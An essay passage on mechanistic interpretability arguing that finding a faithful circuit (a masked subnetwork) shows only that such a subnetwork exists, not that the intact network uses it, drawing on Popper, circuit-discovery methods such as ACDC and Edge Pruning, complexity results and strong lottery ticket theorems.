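# Why claims that a network contains a subnetwork computing a function are cheap to confirm

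## Networks, masks and the claim that a subnetwork exists

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal parts. Much of the work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of how the whole network performs some task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. Researchers usually support this explanation by switching off everything outside the circuit and finding that what is left still performs the task.

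That experiment confirms that the network contains a part that can do the task. It doesn't show whether the intact network uses that part to do the task. This distinction matters because large networks, even untrained ones, contain such parts for a great many tasks.

### Components, edges and masks

We can draw a neural network as a graph whose nodes are components, which turn input numbers into output numbers, and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. For example, a network might have a single input x, two components A and B, and an output that adds the values it receives. A returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. B flips the sign of its input, then applies the same rule. The four edges are x→A, x→B, A→output and B→output. This network computes the absolute value of x. For an input of 3, A returns 3 and B returns 0, and for −3, A returns 0 and B returns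 3, so the output is 3 both times.

A mask is a list of 0s and 1s that records which parts of a network stay on. With the edges in the order above, the mask (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves the toy network whole. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps the route through A and cuts the route through B. If cut edges carry zero, the remaining network computes max(0, x) instead of |x|. Researchers call what remains a subnetwork, and its weights are unchanged. The toy network has 16 masks, which give four functions: one mask gives |x|, three give max(0, x), three give max(0, −x), and nine give zero for every input.

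The components of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which transform each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which every later component reads, so an edge runs from each component to every component in a later layer. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which gives about 2 to the power of 32,000 possible masks. A mask can also cover whole components, which gives fewer possibilities, or single weights, which gives far more.

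Many of the examples in this literature come from one task on GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which in their account find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

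### Switching a part off

A component downstream of a cut edge still needs a number as input, so whoever applies a mask has to choose one. Replacing a part's output in this way is called ablation, and three kinds are common. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation, which many papers call interchange ablation, replaces it with the part's output on another input, usually a "corrupted" version of the sentence with the names changed.

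A subnetwork's behaviour depends on the ablation, so it is undefined until the ablation is specified. Suppose the toy network's inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and we run it on the input 1 with the mask (1, 0, 1, 0). Under zero ablation, the output is 1. Under mean ablation, it is 1.75, because B's average output over the four inputs is 0.75. Under resample ablation with −2 as the other input, it is 3, because B contributes 2.

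Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the average activation, and zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the fact that a name appears at a given position but loses which name it is. It also loses the fact that one name occurs twice, which an average over IOI sentences would have kept. Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation, arguing that zeros and averages both push a network into states it never reaches on real text.

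Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) take the opposite side in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, concluding that a part "switched off" by resample or mean ablation still passes on much of its original information, and that only replacing its signal with zeros removes that information. They compared the signals on GPT-2 small's edges before and after ablation on the IOI task. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.996 under resample ablation and 0.943 under mean ablation, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. But I would expect similar signals from two sentences that differ only in their names, and the figures don't show that information about the missing name still gets through.

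The dispute affects scores for faithfulness, which is how closely the masked network reproduces the full model's behaviour on a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues measured it as the gap in logit difference between model and circuit. The gap was 0.46, so their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the same circuit scored lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and the score also depended on whether the ablation covered whole heads or single edges. Yu and colleagues report a much larger swing for another IOI circuit, which an automated method had found using resample ablation. When everything outside this circuit was set to zero, it chose the right name 51.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Either the circuit lacks something essential or the zeros broke it, and we can't tell which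 from the accuracy alone.

A faithful circuit may still leave things out. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, yet an account of the model that mentions only one of them is wrong. Hence a second requirement, completeness: nothing outside the circuit can do the task. Their test removes a set of components K from both the circuit C and the model M, and compares the average logit differences F that result. For every K inside C, the gap

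$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets gave small gaps for the IOI circuit, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09. Yu and colleagues use a simpler test, which is to remove the entire circuit and see whether the rest of the network still performs the task.

### How researchers find masks

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automated methods search for a mask directly, and they fall into roughly three families.

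ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, removes edges greedily. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each component, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, runs the network after each ablation, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays removed. Otherwise the algorithm restores it. On a task about completing years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The method requires a run of the network for each edge, and the result can depend on the order in which it visits them.

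Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids that cost by estimating the effect of every cut at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score of an edge from u to v as

$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ is u's output on the normal sentence, $x_u'$ is its output on the corrupted one, and the gradient is the rate at which the task measure $\mathcal{L}$ changes with v's input. Multiplying the change in u's output by this rate gives a linear estimate of the effect of resample ablation, up to sign. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the whole calculation needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The user then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

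The estimate is rough. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this to EAP needing only to rank the edges correctly. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input.

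The third family trains the mask. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, introduced the approach as subnetwork probing, to find out which linguistic tasks a model's existing weights could already perform. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. Gradient descent can't adjust a list of 0s and 1s, because it needs quantities that change smoothly, so the method gives each mask entry an adjustable number θ and uses θ to generate a soft entry z between 0 and 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out the recipe. Draw u at random between 0 and 1, and compute

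$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\theta\right)\right),\qquad z=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\bigr)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the transition is. The second formula stretches that range slightly past both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, each happens about 17% of the time. The higher θ is, the more likely z is to be 1 rather than 0.

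The network then runs with the soft mask in place. In the original method z multiplies a weight, so "off" means zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by blending activations: a part passes on z times its normal output plus (1 − z) times its corrupted output. Training lowers the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_z(x_j),y_j\bigr)\bigr]\;+\;\lambda\sum_i P(z_i\neq 0)$$

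The first term is the masked network's average error ℓ on n examples, where $y_j$ is the target output for $x_j$. The second is the expected number of parts still on, and λ sets the penalty for each. This expected number varies smoothly with the θs, although the count itself jumps, because each entry is nonzero with probability σ(θ + β log 11). Gradient descent adjusts the θs until the loss stops falling, and a threshold then turns every entry into 0 or 1.

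Suppose someone trains a mask on the toy network, using zero ablation and max(0, x) as the target output. On negative inputs the route through B adds error, so training removes one of B's edges. The other edge then has no effect on the output, so the penalty removes it too. The resulting mask, (1, 0, 1, 0), leaves a subnetwork that computes max(0, x), although the whole network doesn't compute that function.

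Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applies this recipe to edges, with KL divergence from the full model as the error and resample ablation for the cuts. In place of a fixed price per edge it has a target sparsity t, and adds λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² to the loss, where s is now the current share of edges removed. They compared the three families on 200 IOI sentences, with about 96.6% of the edges cut:

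| Method | How it chooses edges | Time (seconds) | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | greedy removal | 18,783 | 0.92 |
| EAP | gradient score | 21 | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | trained mask | 2,756 | 0.25 |

By their calculation, picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this sparsity only the trained mask did better than chance. EAP does badly here and well in its own paper because this comparison measures agreement with the model's outputs, while the EAP paper measures agreement with circuits that people had drawn by hand. Edge Pruning was also run on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger. The resulting circuit kept 1,041 of 3.87 million edges and reached 79.25% accuracy on a logic task, compared with 82% for the full model.

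DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains masks over weights and edges together, under zero ablation. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term falls as the masked network gives more probability to the full model's own answer. The second is computed with the mask flipped, so that only what lies outside the circuit runs, and it falls as the answers from that remainder approach an even spread over the options. The third is the average openness of the masks. On IOI the method kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges and got every test sentence right, while the remainder scored 49.2%. Most mask-training losses have no term like the second, so they don't constrain what is left outside the circuit.

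### The existence claim and the use claim

All these methods deliver a mask together with a measured error. What the pair establishes can be written down exactly. Let $f_m$ be the network under mask m, with a stated ablation. Let g be the function that defines the task, D the distribution of inputs, ℓ a measure of error and ε a tolerance. The existence claim is

$$\exists\, m\in\{0,1\}^N:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_m(x),\,g(x)\bigr)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

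The claim is that at least one mask over the network's N parts brings the average error down to ε or less. Authors often also cap the number of 1s in the mask. The function g may be the correct answer or the full model's own output, in which case the error measures faithfulness. A mask that makes the claim true is called a witness, and one witness is enough to prove the claim. The DiscoGP mask for IOI is a witness, with zero error on its test sentences.

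The use claim is that the unmasked network f performs the task using the computation that the circuit describes. In the toy network, (1, 0, 1, 0) is a perfect witness for max(0, x) over all numbers, but the use claim is plainly false because the intact network returns 3 for an input of −3. Real cases are harder to judge because the circuit and the model usually give much the same answers, and may or may not reach them in the same way.

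Papers often define a circuit by use and then score it by existence. Seth and colleagues, whose paper presents a software library called CircuitKIT, describe a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". Wang and colleagues call it the subgraph "responsible for some behavior". The standard faithfulness score, as the CircuitKIT paper gives it, is

$$F(C)=\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

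where $y_{\text{clean}}$ and $y_{\text{corrupt}}$ are the full model's task scores on normal and corrupted inputs, and $y_{\text{circuit}}$ is the masked network's. A value of 1 means that the masked network does as well as the model. All three quantities come from final outputs, so a subnetwork that reached the right answers by a route the model never takes would also score 1. CircuitKIT reports further checks beside this score, among them a comparison with random subgraphs of the same size. Bhaskar and colleagues concede the point about their own method: even a circuit with perfect faithfulness, they write, can misrepresent the computations in the full model.

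## Why an existence claim is easy to confirm and hard to refute

### One instance is enough to confirm it

The claim that a suitable subnetwork exists is what the philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called a strictly existential statement. His example is "there are black ravens". One black raven verifies it, but no observation can refute it, because the statement sets no limit on where or when the raven lives and no search can cover every place and time. By contrast, a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens verifies it. Popper called both types "unilaterally decidable" because observation can settle each of them in only one direction.

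Negating a universal statement gives an existential one, and vice versa. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine", and one working machine would refute it. Popper held that a scientific statement must be refutable in this way, and he classed existential statements that stand alone as metaphysical.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper defended this with a deliberately absurd claim, that there is a finite sequence of Latin couplets which makes the Devil appear at once if pronounced in the right manner at a certain time and place. A successful recital would verify the claim, but a failed one wouldn't refute it, because the speaker may have had the wrong words, manner or time. Popper added that in an infinite or sufficiently large universe any existential statement is "almost logically true", a phrase he took from Rudolf Carnap.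 Roughly, the more places there are to look, the more certain it is that one of them contains an instance. If support is measured by probability, the claim about the Devil must then have a probability of 1, whatever anyone observes. Popper believed the claim was false, but he held that observation couldn't be the reason for rejecting it.

Large networks also contain many subnetworks to search, and the strong lottery ticket theorems formalize this idea for untrained random networks.

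Popper had an answer for the existence claims that physicists and chemists make all the time. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The element, hafnium, was then found. The bare statement "there is an element 72" had helped little in the search. Bohr's theory also specified what the element would be like, and those predictions could have been wrong. In a later footnote, Popper restricted his verdict to isolated existential statements and allowed that one inside a larger theory can make the whole theory easier to test.

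"Some subnetwork of GPT-2 small performs the IOI task" is an isolated statement. Wang and colleagues' account of their IOI circuit is closer to the hafnium case because it assigns specific functions to specific heads, and evidence that one of those heads does something else would count against it. Faithfulness scores test only the isolated statement that some subnetwork performs the task.

### What changes when someone names the mask

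Leaving out the tolerance for error, the existence claim has two quantifiers, "there is a mask" and "for all inputs":

$$\exists\, m\;\forall x:\; f_m(x)=g(x)$$

Once a researcher names a mask, only the second quantifier is left, and the claim becomes a universal one that a single input can refute. Take the claim that some mask makes the toy network compute |x|, and suppose that the proposed witness is (1, 0, 1, 0). The input −3 refutes the proposal, because the subnetwork returns 0. But the existence claim survives. There are 15 other masks, and one of them, (1, 1, 1, 1), does compute |x|. To refute the existence claim itself, we would have to show

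$$\forall m\;\exists\, x:\; f_m(x)\neq g(x)$$

which means finding a counterexample for every mask, possibly a different one each time.

With a tolerance ε, even a specific mask can give some wrong answers without being refuted. Refuting it takes a sample of inputs on which its average error is clearly above ε. Failure on that sample doesn't refute the claim that a circuit exists, and the researcher can search for another one with a different random seed or a looser size limit.

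The order of the quantifiers also matters. The claim that each input has some mask that gives the right answer is much weaker than the claim that one mask gives the right answer for every input. For example, let g(x) be x when x is a positive even number and 0 otherwise. For each input, some mask of the toy network computes g(x), but no single mask does so for all inputs. Someone who looks for a new circuit on each prompt can therefore succeed every time without finding a circuit for the task.

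### Trying every mask

Popper's argument depends on the domain being unlimited, because we can't search the whole world to establish that something doesn't exist. A network with N parts has a finite number of masks, 2 to the power of N. Popper distinguished strictly universal statements from statements about a finite class, such as "no human being now living is taller than 8 feet". Someone with enough time could settle the latter by checking each member. By this standard, an existence claim about one particular network can be refuted by checking every mask, at least on a fixed list of inputs.

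Refuting an existence claim is easy in the toy network. Suppose the claim is that some mask makes the network return x unchanged. On the input −1, the four functions give 1, 0, 1 and 0. None of them gives −1, so the claim is false. We could also refute it without listing the functions, because neither A nor B can output a negative number, so no sum of their outputs can be negative. An argument like this rules out every mask at once, but it depends on knowing something simple about every subnetwork, and such facts are hard to find for a trained transformer.

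Checking every subset of a circuit is feasible only when the circuit is small. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer edges, and it tests every subset of 19 of the resulting circuits, each with at most 13 edges, for a total of 5,952 masks. In 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset was still faithful, which refutes the claim that a smaller faithful circuit exists inside them. In the worst of the other eight, the method had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. The smallest matched circuit from a model without this training had 68 edges, and testing all its subsets at a billion a second would take more than 9,000 years. The full graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, by the count in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), so its number of masks has 9,781 digits.

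In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a cleverer method could avoid trying every candidate in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks built from layers of simple neurons. Their circuits are sets of neurons, and all neurons outside the set are off. One of their problems is to take a network, one input and a size limit u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that there is none. Without the size limit, the whole network would always be a correct answer.

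They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. The result gives Popper's asymmetry a computational form. If the circuit exists, it serves as a short proof that can be checked with one run of the network, but as far as anyone knows, there is in general no comparably short proof that a circuit doesn't exist.

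The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is then complete for a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains questions of the form "is there an m such that for all x". Even checking a proposed circuit is hard, because any possible input could be a counterexample. Confirming a claim is therefore easy only when it concerns a list of prompts, or an average that we can estimate by sampling. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

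The problem stays hard even when the network has few layers. Unless widely held conjectures about computation are false, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed distance of the smallest. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so we have no efficient general way to learn how common they are.

An easier problem, which can be solved efficiently, is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input, together with one neuron that the circuit can't do without. The circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons. To find it, we can switch neurons off one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron switched off is the indispensable one, and the circuit is that neuron plus those still on. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the greedy method of Conmy and colleagues, does well because it solves problems of this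 easier type. If that's right, a circuit found by ACDC confirms that one exists, but when ACDC fails to find a circuit below some size, we learn little about whether there is one.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far points the other way. They also say researchers could translate the single-input problem into a logical satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. If a solver proved that there was no solution, that would refute the existence claim for that input, whereas a circuit search that merely failed to find one would not.

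### How much choice a mask gives

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report an IOI circuit that keeps 1,158 of GPT-2 small's edges, or 3.56%. The number of ways to choose that many edges is a binomial coefficient, and its logarithm gives the amount of choice in bits:

$$\log_2\binom{32{,}491}{1{,}158}\approx 7{,}200$$

Picking out one mask of this size thus takes about 7,200 yes-or-no decisions, or bits. The number can be large even when a circuit keeps a small percentage of the edges. The CodeLlama circuit of Bhaskar and colleagues kept only about 0.03% of them, but the same calculation gives about 13,800 bits because that model has many more edges to choose from.

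Each IOI prompt offers a choice between two names, so n prompts allow 2 to the power of n patterns of answers. Masks of 7,200 bits can produce at most 2 to the power of 7,200 patterns, so they can't match every possible pattern on more than 7,200 prompts. On 200 prompts, however, masks outnumber the possible patterns by a factor of about 2 to the power of 7,000. The count therefore doesn't rule out that a search could find a mask for any chosen set of answers, including wrong ones.

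The number of masks is only an upper limit on the number of behaviours, so it doesn't show how many there are or whether the one we want is among them. The toy network's 4 bits of choice, for instance, allow up to 16 functions but give only four. We also shouldn't use the number of masks to calculate how many would pass a test by luck. If each mask's answers were independent random guesses, it would get 200 prompts right with probability $2^{-200}$, and we could expect $2^{7{,}000}$ masks to pass. But the masks share the same weights, many differ only in edges that hardly affect the output, and many others break the network altogether.

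Held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in the search, largely remove the worry about fitting. Suppose a mask gives wrong answers more than 1% of the time. Its chance of getting n independent prompts all right is below $0.99^n$. In a search over all masks of this size, the chance that at least one such mask gets through is at most

$$2^{7{,}200}\times 0.99^{\,n}$$

and this bound drops below 5% only when n reaches about 500,000. For one mask, fixed before anyone draws the new prompts, the first factor is 1 instead, and about 300 prompts are enough. So a researcher who tests a finished circuit on a few hundred fresh prompts can be fairly confident that the search didn't just fit the mask to the old ones, provided that the fresh prompts come from the distribution the claim is about.

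But the test only covers the masked network, and even a subnetwork that computes the function exactly, like the one for max(0, x) in the toy network, can be a wrong description of the intact network.

### How far a successful search should move us

Let U be the claim that the model uses a circuit of the kind in question, and E the finding that a search has produced a small, faithful one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of E on the odds of U:

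$$\frac{P(U\mid E)}{P(\text{not }U\mid E)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(E\mid U)}{P(E\mid \text{not }U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. When E is about as likely without U as with it, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher starts out 30% confident in U. She thinks the search would succeed 95% of the time if the model used such a circuit, and 90% of the time if it didn't, because a large network contains so many subnetworks. If the search succeeds, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and her confidence rises only to 31%. If it fails, the ratio is 0.05/0.10, and her confidence drops to 18%. Failure would be more informative, but she hardly expects it. Now suppose she instead runs an experiment with a result that has an 80% chance if U is true and a 10% chance if it's false. If she gets that result,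 the ratio is 8 and her confidence rises from 30% to 77%.

This result depends on the 90%. If searches succeeded only 1% of the time in models that don't use such a circuit, a successful search would raise her confidence from 30% to 98%. So people who disagree about whether faithful circuits are good evidence of use or nearly worthless may differ only about this number, not the logic.

The best argument for a low probability of E without U is that E is more specific than "some mask works". Researchers report small circuits with high scores, and the more demanding the finding, the less often we should expect it without U. I think this is right, but the argument's strength depends on how much choice the search had. A circuit of three edges in GPT-2 small would leave about 42 bits of choice, and a search with so little freedom would struggle to match arbitrary answers. At 7,200 bits the argument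 is much weaker. In either case, the probability has to come from theorems or from searches in networks known to lack the mechanism, because a faithfulness score doesn't show how often other networks would have scored as well.

Popper made a similar point without using probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that evidence in favour of almost any theory is easy to get, and should count only when it comes from a "risky" prediction, one that might well have failed. His example was Einstein's prediction that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very improbable under Newtonian physics and was confirmed by Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919. The prediction that a circuit search will succeed is risky only if the search would probably have failed in a model that didn't use the circuit.

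### Rocks, walls and masked networks

Philosophers of mind met a related problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is in a slightly different physical condition at each of four successive moments. If we label the first and third conditions "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. John Searle made a similar argument about a wall in 1992. If these arguments work, we learn nothing about an object from the fact that its states can be mapped to those of a program.

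David Chalmers gave the best-known reply, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops further. On this view, it must also be true that, under the same mapping, the rock would have followed the automaton's rules if it had started in another state or received another input. Chalmers also required the parts of the computation to correspond to parts of the object, with matching causal relations between them. Labels attached to four past moments don't meet these conditions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) dismisses the wall on similar grounds, because the wall doesn't produce independent outputs in response to distinct inputs, even though its molecules keep moving.

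A masked network meets Chalmers's conditions, which the rock fails. It has real parts with real causal relations between them. It often produces the right name for a sentence that nobody used in the search, and when the names change, its answer changes as it should. Chalmers's reply still doesn't remove the problem for circuits, because the use claim is about the intact network, and the masked network is a different system. Putnam left the rock unchanged and took unlimited freedom in how to label it, whereas a circuit researcher has less freedom and doesn't relabel anything, but does change the network.

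A stronger triviality result leaves the network intact. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues about mappings that let researchers control the network's states in the way an algorithm prescribes. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every network that meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for the task it solves. (Roughly, the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm, and its layers mustn't lose information.) These mappings satisfy the demand about what would have happened, so that demand alone doesn't rule them out. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the mappings they had proved must exist, whereas training a mask usually finds a witness.

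Geiger and colleagues accept that these strange mappings count as implementations, but not that all of them explain anything. They think a good explanation should help predict what the system will do on unobserved inputs, and that it is more likely to do so if the mapping follows how the system works. By this standard, a circuit should predict the intact model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

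The IOI circuit doesn't always match the full model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested it on two variants of the IOI prompt, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the right name also appears more than once. The circuit did better than the full model on both. It contains heads that detect repeated names, but because of the cut edges, only the second mention of the wrong name still has a path to them. In the full model, the repeated right name can also reach those heads and cause confusion. The researchers had to add 10 edges to the circuit for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to describe how the full model handles the variants. If they had looked only at the circuit's accuracy on the new prompts, they would have counted the missing edges as a success.

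## Theorems on what random networks contain

### Two lottery ticket hypotheses

Finding a subnetwork that computes a function is weaker evidence that the network uses it if such subnetworks often exist in networks that don't use them. Untrained networks are the clearest test. Their weights are random and independent of any task, so the intact network has no mechanism for a given task. If a mask still leaves a subnetwork that performs the task, the network contains that subnetwork without using it.

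Several theorems show that such masks exist once the random network is large enough. They grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis about training, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) describes the experiment behind it. Frankle and Carbin trained a large network, removed most of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained this smaller network alone. It performed as well on test data as the large one and trained faster. They conjectured that large networks generally contain a small subnetwork whose initial weights let it train this well. The subnetwork still needs training before it can do the task.

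The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs about as well as a trained network, with its random weights unchanged. Ramanujan and colleagues proposed it in 2019, after researchers had found such subnetworks, now called strong lottery tickets, by searching for masks in untrained networks. Only this version of the lottery ticket hypothesis matches the existence claims of circuit research, because a mask can switch weights off but can't adjust them.

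### The first proof and its cost

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It involves a target network g, whose behaviour we want to reproduce, and a larger host network f, whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. Both are fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The mask switches off individual weights by setting them to zero.

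For a target with l layers of d neurons each, Malach and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the host has a mask m for which

$$\sup_{\|x\|\le 1}\bigl|f_m(x)-g(x)\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

This limits the error on the worst input, whereas the existence claim defined earlier limits only the average error.

The proof assumes that inputs have length at most 1, that no layer of the target can make a vector longer, and that no target weight is larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$. Some limit on the inputs is unavoidable, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output and therefore any error too. The host needs twice as many layers as the target. If the target's input also consists of d numbers, the added layers must have a width of about

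$$\frac{64\,d^5\,l^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2d^2l}{\delta}$$

For a modest target with d = 100, l = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 10¹⁹ neurons per layer.

Much of the host network's required size comes from the way the proof approximates a single target weight w. A signal that passes through a hidden neuron in the host is multiplied by two random weights, one incoming and one outgoing. The proof requires a neuron whose incoming weight is within ε of w and whose outgoing weight is within ε of 1. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability roughly ε², so the host needs about 1/ε² candidate neurons for each target weight. The errors of all the weights also add up, so each weight needs a much tighter tolerance than the network as a whole.

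The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any network that anyone could build. As Malach and colleagues point out, though, it implies that masked random networks can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, since ordinary neural networks can.

### Adding up random weights

In 2020, Orseau and colleagues found a construction that needs a much smaller random network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) independently found another in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*. Both approximate a target weight with the sum of several random weights instead of looking for a single random weight close to it.

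Suppose the host offers five parallel routes from an input to an output, with weights 0.62, −0.41, 0.83, −0.27 and 0.15, and the target weight is 0.37. The best single route has weight 0.15 and misses by 0.22. But parallel routes add up, so a mask that keeps three of them gives

$$0.62-0.41+0.15=0.36$$

which misses by only 0.01. Five weights have 32 subsets, and their sums come within 0.07 of every target between −0.5 and 0.5. The same five routes therefore serve for other targets under other masks. For −0.37, for instance, we can keep the route with weight −0.41 and cut the rest.

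Each additional random weight doubles the number of sums, so the number of weights needed should grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The mathematician George Lueker proved this in 1998. If we draw

$$n\ge C\log\frac{2}{\min\{\varepsilon,\delta\}}$$

numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, where C is a fixed constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset.

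A rough count makes the result plausible. The sum of k such numbers mostly falls within a distance of about $\sqrt{k}$ from zero, so one particular subset of size k lands within ε of the target with a probability of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets of that size. With n = 30 and k = 15, that is 155 million subsets, and we should expect more than 50,000 of them to come within 0.001 of 0.37. An average alone doesn't guarantee a hit, because subsets overlap and the hits could be bunched into a few lucky draws. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, rule this out for subsets of a fixed size. If Y is the number of hits, then

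$$P(Y>0)\ge\frac{(\mathbb{E}[Y])^2}{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}$$

and they show that the right-hand side stays above a fixed constant. The count also shows that a host with weights to spare contains a great many suitable masks for the same target.

Orseau and colleagues get the logarithm differently, by drawing the host's weights from a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|. Small values are more common in this distribution, so the host has weights on every scale. To build a target weight, we go through the random weights from large to small and keep one whenever the remainder is big enough for its scale. For the target with d = 100 and l = 10, they calculate that 630 random neurons per target weight are enough, while the bound of Malach and colleagues is on the order of 10¹⁵. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues holds for uniform and normally distributed weights, so it doesn't need the special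 distribution.

The construction also worked on a trained two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. This network had 397,000 weights and classified 97.19% of test images correctly. For each weight, a solver searched about 21 random numbers for the subset whose sum best matched it. The network built from these sums had the same accuracy, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

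### From one weight to a whole network

In a ReLU network the parallel routes run through hidden neurons, and each neuron responds to inputs of only one sign. A neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b contributes b·max(0, ax). If a is positive, this equals abx for positive x and zero for negative x. If a is negative, it equals abx for negative x and zero for positive x. The function wx splits in the same way:

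$$wx=\max(0,wx)-\max(0,-wx)$$

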